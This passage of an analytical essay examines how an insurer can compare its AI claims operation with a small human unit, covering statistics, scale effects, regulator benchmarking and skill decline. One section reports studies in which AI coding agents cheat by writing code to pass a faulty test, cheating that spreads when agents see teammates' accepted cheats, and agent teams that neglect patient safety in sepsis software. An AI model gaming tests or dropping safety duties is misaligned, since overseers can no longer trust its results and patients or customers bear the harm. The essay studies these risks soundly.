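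Over the first four seasons, the bots' average went up once and then down twice, but the intervals are so wide that, as Metaculus pointed out, the true score could have been about −15 throughout. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the gap shrank by almost 19 points. The 95% interval for that change is roughly 10 to 28 points, so luck in the choice of questions can't plausibly explain it.

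Whether the professionals were still ahead in spring 2026 is much harder to settle. The interval extends 3.62 points either side of −1.25, which implies a standard error of about 1.82. Multiplying that by the square root of the 99 questions gives a standard deviation of 18.2 points from question to question. To detect a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power, Metaculus would need

n = (2.8 × 18.2 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650 questions

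Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about seventeen tournaments of 99 questions each, and the bots would have changed many times before the last one. With one tournament's 99 questions, Metaculus had only about a one in ten chance of detecting it, though it could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points.

The spring comparison was nevertheless much more precise than the one in the second quarter of 2025, when the standard deviation was about 42 points. The number of questions rose only from 93 to 99. The most likely reason for the added precision is that the bots' forecasts had become more like the professionals', leaving fewer large disagreements where luck could affect the result, although the mix of question types also changed.

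The spring result also depends on the measure. The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close. If each question were a fair coin toss, the professionals would win that many less than 1% of the time. Someone interested in which side is usually closer could therefore conclude that people were still ahead, but choosing that measure after seeing the results makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

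Metaculus's professionals can use AI tools in their research, so they are not quite a human-run shadow unit. The intervals also reflect only luck in the questions. Metaculus had a single team of ten, so we can't tell from its results how well a different team of ten would have done.

### No significant difference isn't equality

A result like this is easy to misread. In the fourth quarter of 2024, bots were 8.9 points behind professionals, with an interval stretching to nearly 19. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a reader commenting on Metaculus's report said they had first taken this to mean that bots were almost as good as professionals. In the next two seasons, the bots were further behind and the difference was significant.

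When a test finds no significant difference, the two sides may be nearly equal, or there may have been too few cases to tell. Metaculus warned against reading its spring result as a tie. Similarly, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that AI's reported parity with skilled human forecasters on the ForecastBench test means only that the two are statistically indistinguishable. An insurer that wanted its AI to look as good as its people could guarantee a finding of "no significant difference" by making the human unit small enough.

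Equivalence tests reverse the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true gap between the two sides is larger than a set margin unless the data show otherwise. The principal chooses this margin, the largest difference too small to matter, before seeing any results. The principal can declare the two sides equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% chance of error.

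If Metaculus had chosen a margin of 5 points in advance, the bots and the professionals would have passed the equivalence test in spring 2026, when the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. With a margin of 3 points, they would have failed. In summer the average gap was smaller, at 0.26 points, but the scores varied more. The 90% interval runs from about −5.5 to 5, so they would have failed even with the 5-point margin.

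These margins are invented, and anyone who chose one after seeing the results could make almost any comparison pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore fixes its margins in advance. The insurer can base its margin on the cost of errors. If correcting a wrong settlement costs £300 on average, a one-percentage-point difference across 990,000 claims costs about £3 million a year, and management can decide whether that is small enough to ignore.

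With its twenty people and an ICC of 0.02, the insurer can't use a margin that narrow. Even if the AI and the people performed equally well, the margin would have to be about 1.9 points for the test to succeed 80% of the time. If management wants to show only that the AI isn't much worse than the people, it can use a one-sided version called a non-inferiority test, which would allow a margin of about 1.6 points.

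To make a one-point margin work in both directions, the insurer could spread the same 10,000 claims over a hundred people who each settle 100. Wages would be about the same, but training would cost more, and each person would need other work for four fifths of the year, preferably away from the AI.

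## Does performance on a small scale predict performance on a large one?

Even if the insurer hired a hundred people and measured their work perfectly, it would know how well people settle 10,000 claims a year, but not how well they would settle 990,000. The AI operation settles 99 times as many claims as the human unit, and part of the gap between their results may come from that difference.

Let h(n) be the quality of people's work when they settle n claims a year, and a(n) the AI's. Then

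a(990,000) − h(10,000) = [a(990,000) − h(990,000)] + [h(990,000) − h(10,000)]

The left-hand bracket compares the AI with people working on the same scale, which is usually the comparison management wants. The right-hand bracket is the effect of size on people. Checking more of the unit's claims makes the estimate of h(10,000) more precise but gives no information about h(990,000), which the insurer can't measure because it no longer has a department of 2,000 claims handlers.

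### How size changes the work

Some costs hardly depend on the number of claims. A fraud database that costs £500,000 a year would add 51p to each of the AI's claims but £50 to each of the unit's, so nobody would buy one for the unit alone. Specialists are also easier to justify when there are more claims. If one claim in 2,000 involves subsidence, where the ground sinks under a house, the unit gets five such claims a year, while 2,000 handlers would get 500. A department that large could employ a subsidence specialist. If the AI does better than the unit's twenty people on these claims, it may only be doing better than non-specialists.

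Organisations also tend to improve with practice. In many factories, each doubling of total output since production began has cut the labour needed per item by a fairly constant percentage, often around 20%. From 10,000 claims to 990,000 is 6.6 doublings, so at that rate the larger operation would need less than a quarter of the labour per claim. That surely overstates the effect for claims handling, because each person settles 500 claims a year whether they have 19 colleagues or 1,999. Only the knowledge that handlers share, such as which garages pad their bills, grows with the size of the department.

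Organisations can lose experience too. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied how much labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour per plane fell at first, then rose again after production slowed in the 1970s. Benkard's explanation was a stock of experience, E, that grows with every plane built and shrinks with time:

E_t = δE_{t−1} + q_{t−1}

Here q is the number of planes built in a month and δ is the share of experience kept from one month to the next. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, or 39% a year. Experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next.

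At that rate, three years after giving 99% of its claims to AI, the insurer would have about a quarter of its old stock of human experience. The true rate could be much lower, because claims handling is very different from building aircraft. But in any model of this type, a unit with steady output eventually forgets as fast as it learns, so its experience stops growing. With 833 claims a month and a 4% monthly loss, the unit's experience would level off at about 21,000 claims.

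An AI model learns nothing from settling a claim unless someone retrains it or lets it keep notes. If the insurer does either, a lesson from one claim, right or wrong, can reach every copy of the model.

Being large has drawbacks for human departments as well. Twenty handlers can agree among themselves on whether a photograph counts as proof of purchase, but two thousand need manuals and managers, and their branches may still apply different rules. The small unit may therefore be more consistent than a full department would be, while having less experience and fewer specialists. Management can't easily tell whether a full human department would perform better or worse overall than the unit, so it doesn't know in which direction to adjust the comparison.

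### When customers learn the rules

A large operation can also change how the people around it behave. Suppose the AI pays for any item under £300 without asking for a receipt, and a dishonest customer considers adding an imaginary £250 camera to a genuine claim. Since 99% of claims go to the AI, the customer would gain £247.50 on average. If only the human unit followed this rule, the average gain would be £2.50 and few customers would bother to find out about the rule, so it could work well there for years and still fail within months in the AI operation.

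Honest businesses may adapt too. If garages notice that the AI never questions a repair bill below £1,200, their bills may rise towards £1,200, including those that reach the twenty people. Statisticians call it interference when the way one group of cases is handled affects the results in another. Assigning claims at random doesn't prevent it, because the AI and the twenty people deal with the same customers and garages.

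### Two operations with the same error rate

Suppose two AI operations each settle 990,000 claims a year and get 1% of them wrong on average. One makes unrelated mistakes. The other makes no mistakes except in one year out of ten, on average, when it misreads a policy clause that applies to 10% of claims and gets all of those claims wrong.

| | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a year | 9,900 | 9,900 |
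| Errors in an ordinary year | About 9,900 | 0 |
| Errors in a one-in-ten bad year | About 10,000 | 99,000 |
| Cost of the bad year at £300 an error | About £3 million | About £30 million |

These are extremes, but it takes very little shared error to make bad years much worse. If an operation settles N claims with an average error rate of p, and errors on any two claims have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of its yearly error count is

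N√(p(1 − p)(r + (1 − r)/N))

This comes to 99 errors when r is zero and about 9,850 when r is 0.01. In the second case, adding more claims barely reduces the variation in the error rate, because the same misreading can affect every claim.

The human unit's results can't reveal this risk in advance, because they contain no information about how correlated the AI's mistakes are. One careless handler affects 500 claims, but a single AI model settles all 990,000, so a flaw in it could affect every claim. In most years the comparison would be falsely reassuring, since the AI would make no mistakes while the people made some. Many people can also make the same mistake at once, for example if a training manual is wrong, so the unit's average doesn't show how bad a year a full human department might have.

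The unit could still help limit the damage once a bad year begins. In a paired comparison, the AI would also process about 40 of the unit's claims each working day and get about four wrong because of the same clause. Someone who investigated the disagreements might find the cause within days, after the AI had wrongly settled one or two thousand claims instead of 99,000.

### Mistakes that spread between agents

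Copies of one model start out with the same weaknesses, and they can pick up new ones by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by disobeying its instructions and writing code just to pass the test.

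When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of earlier work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a statement in the team's instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that statement, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. In another experiment, which used teams of 256 and an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated, so team size alone had little effect.

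Seeing another agent cheat made far more difference. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others always worked honestly. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. On a second problem, cheating didn't spread, with none of 3,055 agents cheating.

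Size can still matter, because a larger group is more likely to include an agent that invents a way to cheat. If each agent had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, there would be a 2% chance of at least one cheat in a group of 20 and a 63% chance in a group of 1,000. A small trial of the AI would therefore usually find no cheating.

The percentages may not hold for the insurer, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The model also matters, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But an insurer might well let its agents look up how other agents settled similar claims, and a bad shortcut could then spread. Neither the twenty people nor a test of a single agent would reveal this.

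### Teams in which nobody checks the whole job

Large operations usually divide their work, which can cause problems even if no agent copies another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running the same model. In each team, a manager split a programming job into eight parts and gave each part to a different agent.

One job was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of those 28, and treating only those 27 would already cost $1,445 a patient on average, so the agents had to decide how much safety to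 give up to save money.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator could not have predicted the results on either task from the other, or from testing one agent.

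Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to fix a danger they had found. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, though the link was weaker for news articles. Group chats and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

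The teams that caught fewer sepsis cases also spent less, so the study shows a change in priorities more than a loss of skill. It also covers only Anthropic's models, and a team of nine isn't large. Still, it shows a risk of dividing work, which a small unit can avoid more easily than a large operation. Each of the insurer's twenty handlers settles a claim from start to finish. If one AI agent checks the policy, another prices the repairs and a third writes to the customer, each may leave it to the others to find a flooded family a hotel. A department of 2,000 people with separate desks could fail in the same way, and the twenty handlers' results wouldn't show that either.

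### How water regulation adjusts for size

Someone who has enough organisations of different sizes to compare can estimate what size does. Each water company in England and Wales is a monopoly in its own area, and Ofwat, the economic regulator, sets limits on their prices every five years. It does so partly by comparing their costs, much as Shleifer proposed. Because the companies differ in size and in the places they serve, Ofwat uses regression, which estimates how costs vary with such characteristics. A simplified version is

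ln(cost) = α + β ln(size) + γ × density + u

If β is 0.9, a company that is 1% larger has costs about 0.9% higher, so its cost per customer is slightly lower. The remainder, u, is the part of a company's costs that its size and the density of its area don't explain. A company with a negative u may be efficient, or it may have an easier job for reasons the model leaves out.

Every merger of water companies leaves Ofwat with fewer to compare. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews UK mergers, therefore has to consider whether such a merger would harm Ofwat's comparisons. In January 2024, Pennon, the owner of South West Water, bought the parent company of SES, which supplies about 750,000 people in Surrey and nearby areas. The CMA's *Decision on duty to refer* (2024) sets out what Ofwat stood to lose when the number of comparators fell from 17 to 16.

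Ofwat and Pennon's consultants, Oxera, agreed that losing one company would reduce the precision of Ofwat's models by between 0% and 5%. The published decision gives only this range, to protect confidential figures. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of companies, so going from 17 companies to 16 would increase them by about 3% (√(17/16) ≈ 1.03).

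The two sides disagreed over a more detailed test. Oxera reran Ofwat's 24 models as if the companies had already merged and found that confidence intervals became 5% to 10% narrower on average, which would mean that losing a company made the comparison more precise. Ofwat objected that the industry average hid harm to individual companies, and calculated that 50% to 60% of its predictions for them became less precise.

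The CMA explained why narrower intervals can mislead. If two similar companies that spend £90 and £130 per home merge, the regulator sees one company spending about £110, close to the industry average. The model then seems to fit better, but the regulator has lost the evidence that such a company can manage on £90, or that the model is missing a reason for the difference. The CMA gave more weight to the simpler calculation based on the number of companies.

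Oxera also found that the merger would usually make Ofwat's efficiency target tougher, an apparent benefit to customers. Ofwat replied that this was a side effect of the formula. An upper-quartile target falls on the fifth most efficient of 17 companies but between the fourth and fifth of 16, so it can get tougher even if no company becomes more efficient.

In May 2024, the CMA found a realistic prospect that Pennon's merger with SES would harm Ofwat's comparisons. To reach a settlement faster, Pennon had already accepted that there was enough evidence for a full investigation. According to the CMA's *Decision on acceptance of undertakings in lieu of reference* (2024), the merger went ahead without that investigation because Pennon promised to keep reporting SES's costs and performance separately, as it already did for Bristol Water. The CMA had cleared Severn Trent's 2016 bid for Dee Valley,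 a smaller company serving the Wrexham and Chester area, without such a promise. Dee Valley's size may have helped, and the CMA expects each further merger to do more harm because fewer comparators remain.

Separate reporting keeps SES in the data, but SES and South West Water now have the same owner, so their results are less independent than before. The insurer would have a more extreme version of this problem if it split its AI's results into seventeen regional reports, because all seventeen would be about the same AI.

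### Why two units aren't enough

The insurer has only one small human unit and one large AI operation. Because the two differ both in size and in who does the work, no regression can estimate how much of the difference in their performance comes from size.

It could borrow a value of β from elsewhere, but a small error in β has a large effect when one operation is 99 times the size of the other. If β were 0.9 for human claims handling, settling 990,000 claims by hand would cost about £63 each instead of the unit's £100. If β were 1.05, it would cost about £126. The AI costs £2 per claim, so it is much cheaper in both cases. But if the people get 95% of claims right and the AI 94%, a size effect of two percentage points could reverse which is more accurate.

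### Plans to rely less on benchmarking

The government thinks water regulation depends too much on comparing companies, even though there are many to compare. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the industry at the government's request, concluded in July 2025 that benchmarking was necessary but that Ofwat hadn't balanced it with enough judgement about individual companies. The Commission also warned that if companies had spent too little on maintenance in the past, allowances based on that spending could be too low as well; adding more companies to the comparison wouldn't fix this if they had all underspent.

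The environment department, Defra, accepted much of this criticism. Its *A new vision for water* (2026) proposes replacing Ofwat with a new water regulator, with teams that know each company's equipment and circumstances. The new regulator would keep benchmarking as one of its tools. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector*, a parliamentary report published in November 2026, calls for the new regulatory framework to be in place by 2030. The government had not yet introduced the necessary bill on 2 December, according to *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, a press release from the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party. Ofwat remains in charge for now.

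The planned teams would be useful to the insurer too. Someone who knows how the AI operation divides up claims, and what its agents can see of each other's work, could spot risks that no comparison with twenty people would reveal.

### Running the AI on a small scale

The insurer can't easily recreate a department of 2,000 people, but it can run a small AI operation. This allows a more useful way of splitting the gap:

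a(990,000) − h(10,000) = [a(990,000) − a(10,000)] + [a(10,000) − h(10,000)]

To estimate both brackets, the insurer could give 10,000 randomly chosen claims to a separate copy of the AI that has no access to the main operation's notes or past settlements. The right-hand bracket compares people and AI on the same scale. The left-hand bracket shows some of what changes when the AI operation grows, such as bad shortcuts spreading between agents. The copy should have the usual budget per claim. Otherwise, the insurer would also be measuring the effect of money.

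The insurer's own archives may hold the best evidence on how size affects human performance. If it once had branches with 20, 100 and 400 handlers, it can compare their error rates, as Ofwat compares water companies, after allowing for the types of claim each branch received. Records from when people settled all 1,000,000 claims also give a rough error rate for a full human department, although customers, policies and fraud have since changed.

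A small copy of the AI still can't reveal every problem in the main operation, because it would misread any policy clause that the main operation misreads and would deal with customers who had already adapted to the main operation's rules. The insurer has to check directly whether the AI's errors cluster around particular clauses and whether customers' behaviour has changed since the AI took over.

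## Does the human unit stay a fixed standard as its skills fade?

Twenty handlers who settle claims by hand, in a company that has mostly stopped doing so, may not stay as good at it as they were. Baseline drift is a change over time in the shadow unit's own performance, and it alters the measured gap even if the AI hasn't changed. If a is the AI's result, h is the people's and Δ is the change from one year to the next, then

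Δ(a − h) = Δa − Δh

Suppose the AI catches 50% of fraudulent claims this year and the people catch 40%. Next year the AI catches 47% and the people 34%. The AI's lead grows from 10 points to 13 because its catch rate falls by 3 points while the people's falls by 6. A manager who tracks only the lead would report a three-point gain, even though the AI now misses a larger share of fraudulent claims.

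Looking at both scores separately would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't show why the people's score fell. If fraudsters have become cleverer, the fall is informative, and management is right to judge the AI against the lower score. If the handlers have become worse at spotting fraud, the subtraction counts their decline in the AI's favor. To tell the two causes apart, management needs evidence of the handlers' skill that doesn't depend on this year's claims.

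### Four causes of drift

Handlers may use AI in another part of their job. Someone who spends three days a week in the unit and two supervising AI agents could get used to having the AI notice things first. Keeping the unit strictly apart from AI avoids this, but it can't undo habits people had before they joined.

Keeping the unit separate from AI doesn't help its handlers stay practised on rare cases, because the unit is too small to receive many of them. With about five subsidence claims a year, handlers who take turns each see one every four years. Even if one person handles all five, the claims come about ten weeks apart.

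The unit can also get worse without anybody losing skill, because good people leave. If five of the twenty have an error rate of 1% and the other fifteen have a rate of 5%, the average is 4%. If the best five resign and their replacements are like the rest, the average rises to 5%. Separation may make resignations more likely, since METR's developers were often unwilling to work without AI and handlers may see little future in a job the company has mostly automated. Recruiting is also a problem, because in ten years the insurer may find that no applicant has ever settled a claim by hand.

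Finally, handlers may secretly use AI, which separation prevents only if someone enforces it. The other causes all tend to lower the unit's score, making the AI look better by comparison. Secret use instead moves the unit's results towards those of whatever AI the handlers consult, which could be better or worse than the handlers themselves.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most direct evidence that using AI makes people worse at working without it comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it in only some examinations.

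The study compares 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen doctors carried out the examinations, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

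The mix of patients also changed, with women making up 62% before the doctors were exposed to AI and 55% after. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for relevant recorded differences, such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the exposure to AI.

Differences that the study didn't record are harder to dismiss. Zhou points out that it isn't clear whether the centres randomly assigned all the later patients to examination without AI. The study also doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do much of their looking. If they were busier that winter, they may have hurried. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that a seasonal pattern or an existing downward trend could explain the fall. Comparing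 these centres with others that never introduced AI would have helped test both explanations.

It is also unclear how much the decline mattered to patients. The doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers don't show a serious effect, but they are too small to rule one out.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% across 734 examinations done with AI. That is about three points higher than the doctors' unaided rate at the time and about three points lower than their unaided rate before the tool arrived. Either difference could be due to chance, but whether AI seems to help depends on which human baseline one picks.

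Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested that earlier trials showing a benefit from AI might have the same problem, because the doctors in their control groups may already have lost some skill by using AI. Zhou is cautious about this, since checking it requires finding out whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had used it before.

### A longer study in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at a single Japanese centre between January 2021 and December 2023. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms. The researchers used propensity score matching, which estimates each patient's chance of being examined with AI from recorded characteristics and pairs patients with similar chances. This left 2,356 patients in each group.

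The study tracked doctors' results with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far they were above or below an expected level. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved over time in rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change there.

Two other doctors, Henry and East, questioned what the centre was finding. There were 31 invasive cancers in the group examined without AI and 16 in the group examined with it. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. They thought it more likely that the groups differed in some way the matching hadn't captured. That is reasonable, but it implies that the matching was imperfect. Matching also makes the two groups of patients similar, but a test for fading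 skill has to compare early unaided examinations with late ones.

Three years is a better test than three months, and the Japanese result is a good reason not to treat the Polish figure as a general rate of decline. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' unaided skill neither improved nor declined. All of this evidence concerns a visual task that takes minutes, so it may not apply to assessing a disputed house fire.

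Doctors in both studies alternated between working with AI and without it. The insurer's handlers would do the same if they split their week between the two, and the insurer can avoid the risk by not letting them.

### Fifteen minutes with an AI assistant

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing seasons and patients. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three such experiments. They recruited 1,222 people online and analysed results from 1,058. Some participants had a chatbot for the first part of a set of problems and then lost it without warning, while others never had it. Everyone finished with the same three problems, unaided, and could skip any of them.

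| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved without AI throughout | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test using its answers. The analysis therefore kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the other, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used an unaided pretest to decide whom to drop. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

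In that experiment's AI group, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference may reflect existing differences between them more than the effect of how they used it.

People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so some of the drop was probably a loss of patience, which would also explain the extra skipping. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had no financial reason to persist. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months. A claims handler with a salary and a manager has more reason to keep going, but might still give up on 140 pages of invoices in the afternoon after a morning of working with the AI.

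### Secret use of AI

The people in the comparison groups had only agreed not to use AI, and they were at home with an internet connection. Asking people afterwards isn't a reliable check either. In the second fractions experiment, 37 members of the AI group said they hadn't used the chatbot, but according to its logs, about six of them had sent it at least one message. They had no obvious reason to hide this, since the rules allowed it and most had sent very few messages. A handler whose job depends on working without AI has much more reason to hide using it.

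The effect on the comparison is easy to calculate in a simple case. If handlers secretly adopt the AI operation's answer on a random fraction c of their claims, then

measured gap = (1 − c)(a − h)

With the AI at 95% correct, the people at 90% and c = 0.3, a five-point gap looks like 3.5 points. If secret AI use spreads over a few years, the people will seem to be catching up. If the AI is less accurate than the people, the people's results will seem to get worse instead.

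A paired comparison can help reveal whether handlers are copying the AI. Suppose the two sides are equally accurate and the AI normally gets wrong a quarter of the claims the people get wrong. If handlers copy the AI on a fifth of their claims, that share rises to 0.8 × 25% + 20% = 40%. Management might welcome the closer agreement, since shared errors make a paired comparison more precise, but it should first ask whether the handlers have started copying the AI's answers. The test works less well if they use a different AI on their phones, because that model may make different mistakes.

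### Freezing the baseline

A principal could measure people once and keep their answers. The record would stay the same if those people later lost their skill, resigned or began secretly consulting a chatbot, and it costs nothing to maintain. But the AI systems may later face different questions from the ones the people answered. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test, the 39 superforecasters made their predictions on a single day in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering new questions ever since.

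The institute can't give a new model the questions from 2024, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. It uses different questions instead and corrects for the change. The correction starts from the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower is better. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* how the institute then adjusts each score for the question's difficulty.

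Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where the crowd's forecast (the "market price") is used to measure difficulty. Subtracting the price's Brier score from the forecaster's shows how much the forecaster improved on the crowd. The other half come from data series such as share prices and inflation. For these, a statistical model jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill, using forecasters who answered some of the same questions.

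GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, their relative standing depended entirely on models in between. In an invented example, model A scores 0.02 worse than the superforecasters on questions from 2024, and model B scores 0.03 better than A on questions from 2025. Model B would therefore be 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. Each comparison in such a chain adds error. If the two in this example each have a standard error of 0.01 and their errors are independent, the result has a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the lead.

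Market questions don't require such a chain, but the comparison is only valid if the crowd forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. If traders now use AI, market prices may have become harder to beat, which would make recent models look worse relative to the old human forecasts than they are.

### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute warned that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

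Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, responded eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The post objected to comparing improving AI with a two-year-old snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which tends to make them more accurate. Good Judgment's earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, had pointed out that AI developers now know what types of question to expect, whereas the superforecasters were seeing those types for the first time.

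Good Judgment is right that the result doesn't show how a superforecasting team would do today. But the forecasters in the human baseline worked alone, and a new round under the same rules would have the same weakness. A frozen baseline isn't necessarily unfair to people, because nobody knows whether superforecasters have improved since 2024 or come to rely on AI.

Good Judgment also complained that some models may just copy the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. But Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters had been given the prices too, and that some mentioned them in their reasoning. Dominus calculated that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly worse than the prices the forecasters had seen. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat the prices.

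Dominus also noticed that the superforecasters' published score on market questions had fallen from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although not one of their forecasts had changed. ForecastBench turns adjusted scores into an index where higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(d + C))

Here d is a forecaster's adjusted score, and C is the average difficulty of all the market questions with known outcomes. The superforecasters' d stayed at −0.0173, but their index fell by nearly five points because C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions joined the pool. On a plot of the published scores, human forecasters would have appeared to be getting worse.

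That formula didn't create Cassi's lead, because the same C applies to both sides on any given day. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, slightly better than the superforecasters' −0.0173. But the human score comes from only 57 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, so the results are too uncertain to show who is ahead. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had been lucky in their mix of easy and hard questions and found that the mix made almost no difference.

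The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results appear to have come out by early December, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July finding in mid-November. Good Judgment predicted that another one-off round would update the human baseline only temporarily, whereas Metaculus renews its baseline every season.

Unlike forecasters, the insurer can give a new AI model the files of claims that people settled in 2024, provided the supplier hasn't trained the model on them. The people's 2024 answers then need no adjustment for difficulty, since the model gets the same claims. But the test shows only how the AI would have done in 2024, with that year's fraud and policy wording.

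### Anchor cases

Anchor cases are cases with known answers that an organisation gives its people repeatedly, so that a change in their results can't come from a change in the work. School examiners similarly reuse some questions in different years' papers to find out whether the pupils or the papers have changed.

In the fraud example, anchors can separate lost skill from harder fraud. The people's detection rate fell from 40% to 34% on ordinary claims. If it fell from 40% to 35% on anchors, about five of the six points are lost skill and one comes from harder fraud. Assuming harder fraud also lowered the AI's rate by one point, the other two points of its three-point fall come from the AI itself getting worse. From the raw gap alone, management would have concluded that the AI had improved by three points.

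The insurer should pick anchor claims that good handlers often get wrong, because fading skill is easier to detect on them. Suppose fading skill raises the odds of an error by half on every claim. An error rate of 4% then becomes 5.9%, and one of 30% becomes 39%. With 500 anchors a year, or 25 per handler, and the usual test, the insurer would detect the change about 28% of the time using the easier claims and 86% of the time using the harder ones. These figures assume that the results are independent and that the same people stay in the unit, so real tests would detect the change somewhat less often.

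Handlers mustn't recognise the anchors. The insurer can change names and dates, mix the anchors in with ordinary work and avoid giving anyone the same file twice. It also has to keep them out of the AI's training data if it wants to test the AI on them as well as the handlers. Even with these precautions, a claim about a stolen DVD player will eventually stand out, and a change in the rules can make an anchor's old answer wrong. Replacing a fifth of the anchors each year leaves 80% in common between one year and the next.

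The answers also need to be reliable, so the anchors have to be claims that someone has investigated thoroughly. That will favour claims where the truth eventually came out, and the unit could be getting worse at other kinds of claims without the anchors showing it.

### Keeping the people in practice

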